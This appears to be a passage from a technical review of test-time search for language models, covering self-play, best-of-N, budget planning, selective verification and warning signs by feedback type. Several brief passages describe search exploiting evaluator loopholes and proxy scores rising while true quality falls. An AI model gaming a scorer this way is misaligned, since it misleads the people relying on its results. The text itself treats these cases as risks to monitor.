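On selected LiveCodeBench problems, self-play raised the average share of correct answers by 35 percentage points without a verifier for the original problem. It did better than a majority vote when the right answer was not already the most common one, and slightly worse when it was. Most of the gain came in the first ten training steps, after which accuracy stayed roughly level.

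Yoshiyama and colleagues kept only problems that the original model solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. Self-play gained almost nothing on the problems that the original model solved in at most 10% of attempts.

Self-play is therefore consistent with the plateau for a fixed model, because training changes the weights and the Python interpreter provides feedback that does not depend on the model's own scoring. The interpreter marks the practice problems reliably, though it provides no information about the answer to the original problem. The proposer can still drift towards problems that earn reward without helping, and Yoshiyama and colleagues say users should monitor this risk.

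### How to tell whether to continue

The proxy score alone cannot show whether further search iterations are helping. In best-of-N, adding candidates to a pool never lowers the highest proxy score, even if true quality falls. Comparing the gain in proxy score with the gain in true quality on a small set of questions is more informative.

A larger search often returns the same answer as a smaller one. Only questions where the answers differ can affect the difference in accuracy, so only those need true labels. Suppose that going from 64 to 256 candidates changes the answer to 40 of 500 questions. If 14 answers go from wrong to right, 6 go from right to wrong and the rest don't change in correctness, accuracy rises by 1.6 points. But a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so it would take more labels to justify running the larger search on every question.

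If the proxy score rises but true quality does not, the feedback is the problem, and the remedies are a better scorer, a smaller search or a more cautious selection rule. If both have stopped rising, the search may need different candidates. When Moshkov and colleagues doubled the first-round attempts by one version of their model from 128 to 256, the score over all 30 problems rose from 135 to 139. For about the same number of tokens, combining 128 attempts by that version with 64 by another scored 159.

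A lack of variety among candidate answers is easy to detect without labels. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) grouped up to 64 answers from small language models by meaning and returned a typical answer from the largest group. With Qwen2.5-3B, this raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 64% to 74%. On open-ended requests, the gain across three models was at most 0.3 points on a 10-point scale, because nearly all the answers to a typical request had the same meaning. Sampling at a higher temperature made the answers more varied but lowered their quality by 0.64 points.

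True labels should come from people or an exact check where possible, because another model may grade too generously. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that averaging 64 automatic gradings gave DeepSeekMath-V2 73.8% on the advanced part of a proof benchmark, about 12 points more than human graders gave it. Combining the gradings a different way gave 57.7%, about 4 points less than the human score. A small set of human grades can show which way of combining the automatic gradings comes closest. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, also recommend evaluating a reward model in the search where it will be used.

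### Planning a budget from a pilot

Iyengar uses a labelled sample to plan how to allocate a search budget. The sample typically contains 8 to 64 answers to each example task, each marked right or wrong and paired with the verifier's verdict. The planner uses this data to estimate how much the tasks differ in difficulty, how often the verifier makes each kind of error, and how often different generators fail on the same tasks. It then calculates the expected success of every combination of generators, samples and judge calls that fits the budget, and picks the best.

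On new tasks, the planner scored within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best allocation in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH because the smallest budgets were too small to buy a single answer from it. Extra judge calls did help on GPQA, but using nine per answer lost 3.8 points because it left too little money for new answers.

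The planner can choose well even if its forecasts are inaccurate. Suppose it predicts success rates of 60% and 55% for two plans that actually achieve 50% and 45%. Both forecasts are 10 points too high, but the planner still picks the better plan. On CodeContests, the largest forecasting error in a set of plans averaged 3 to 9 points, depending on the budget, while the chosen plan fell only 0.2 to 1.2 points short of the best one.

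The figures of 0.02 to 0.8 are for versions of the planner suited to each setting. On software issues, a simpler version that assumed the same verifier error rates for every issue lost 2.4 points. The pilot must also resemble the real work. When Iyengar used only old coding agents to forecast the results of newer ones, every method that used a small pilot greatly underestimated their success. A new generator or verifier therefore needs a new pilot.

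Iyengar also tested stopping each task at the first accepted answer, since later accepted answers are no more likely to be right. This saved 5% to 25% of the budget on CodeContests with about the same success. Using the saved budget on tasks that still had no accepted answer raised success by 0.56 points on average.

### Scoring cheaply and verifying selectively

Some verifiers are accurate but expensive, such as a long test suite or a human expert. A reward model can then decide which candidates are worth checking. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out the cheapest way to find an answer that passes. Let g be the cost of generating and scoring a candidate, v the cost of checking it, and h(r) the chance that a candidate with score r passes. The best rule checks a candidate when h(r) is above a threshold τ, which solves

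$$v\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(h(r)-\tau,\,0)\big]=\tau g.$$

The expected total cost is then v/τ.

Suppose generating a candidate takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 10. One candidate in five gets a high score and has a 30% chance of passing, while the others have a 1% chance. The threshold for checking is a 20% chance of passing, so only the high-scoring candidates are checked, and finding one that passes takes 50 units on average. Checking every candidate would take about 162. If generating took 10 units and checking took 1, the threshold would be about 0.6%, and checking every candidate would be best.

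Nobody knows h(r) for a new question, so the researchers' method, ADAP, works in rounds with growing budgets. Each round adds new candidates and checks the highest-scoring ones, until one passes. ADAP assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, the same condition that prevents best-of-N accuracy from falling. Under this assumption, the researchers prove that ADAP's expected compute is at most 154 times that of the ideal rule. This bound is loose, but it holds for every question with a findable answer.

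ADAP always found a correct answer on HMMT and LiveCodeBench, using 2.9 and 5.5 times less compute, respectively, than the most efficient fixed policy that also always found one. With the same average compute budget as ADAP, the best fixed policy succeeded in 74.4% of trials on HMMT and 88% on LiveCodeBench. The comparison left out questions with no correct answer among the stored candidates. ADAP would keep searching on such questions, so a real system also needs a compute limit.

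### Behavior and warning signs by type of feedback

| Feedback | Usual behavior with more search | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Exact proof checker | Success keeps rising, more and more slowly; false rejections add cost | A surprisingly short proof, or one that uses contradictory assumptions |
| Programmed evaluator | Long runs of improvement, until ideas run out or the search finds a loophole | A sudden jump in score that disappears under a stricter or more realistic test |
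| Learned reward model or LLM judge | Early gains, then a plateau or decline that depends on the scorer and task | The proxy score rises while true quality stays level or falls |
| Verifier trained on expert assessments | Large gains over several rounds, then long flat stretches | Unanimous approval of proofs that human graders reject |
| Agreement among a fixed model's answers | Levels off at the most common answer | Nearly all the answers agree, or a wrong answer gains votes |
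| Tests on self-made practice problems | Fast gains if the model sometimes solves the original problem, then a plateau | Practice scores rise but answers to the original problem do not improve |
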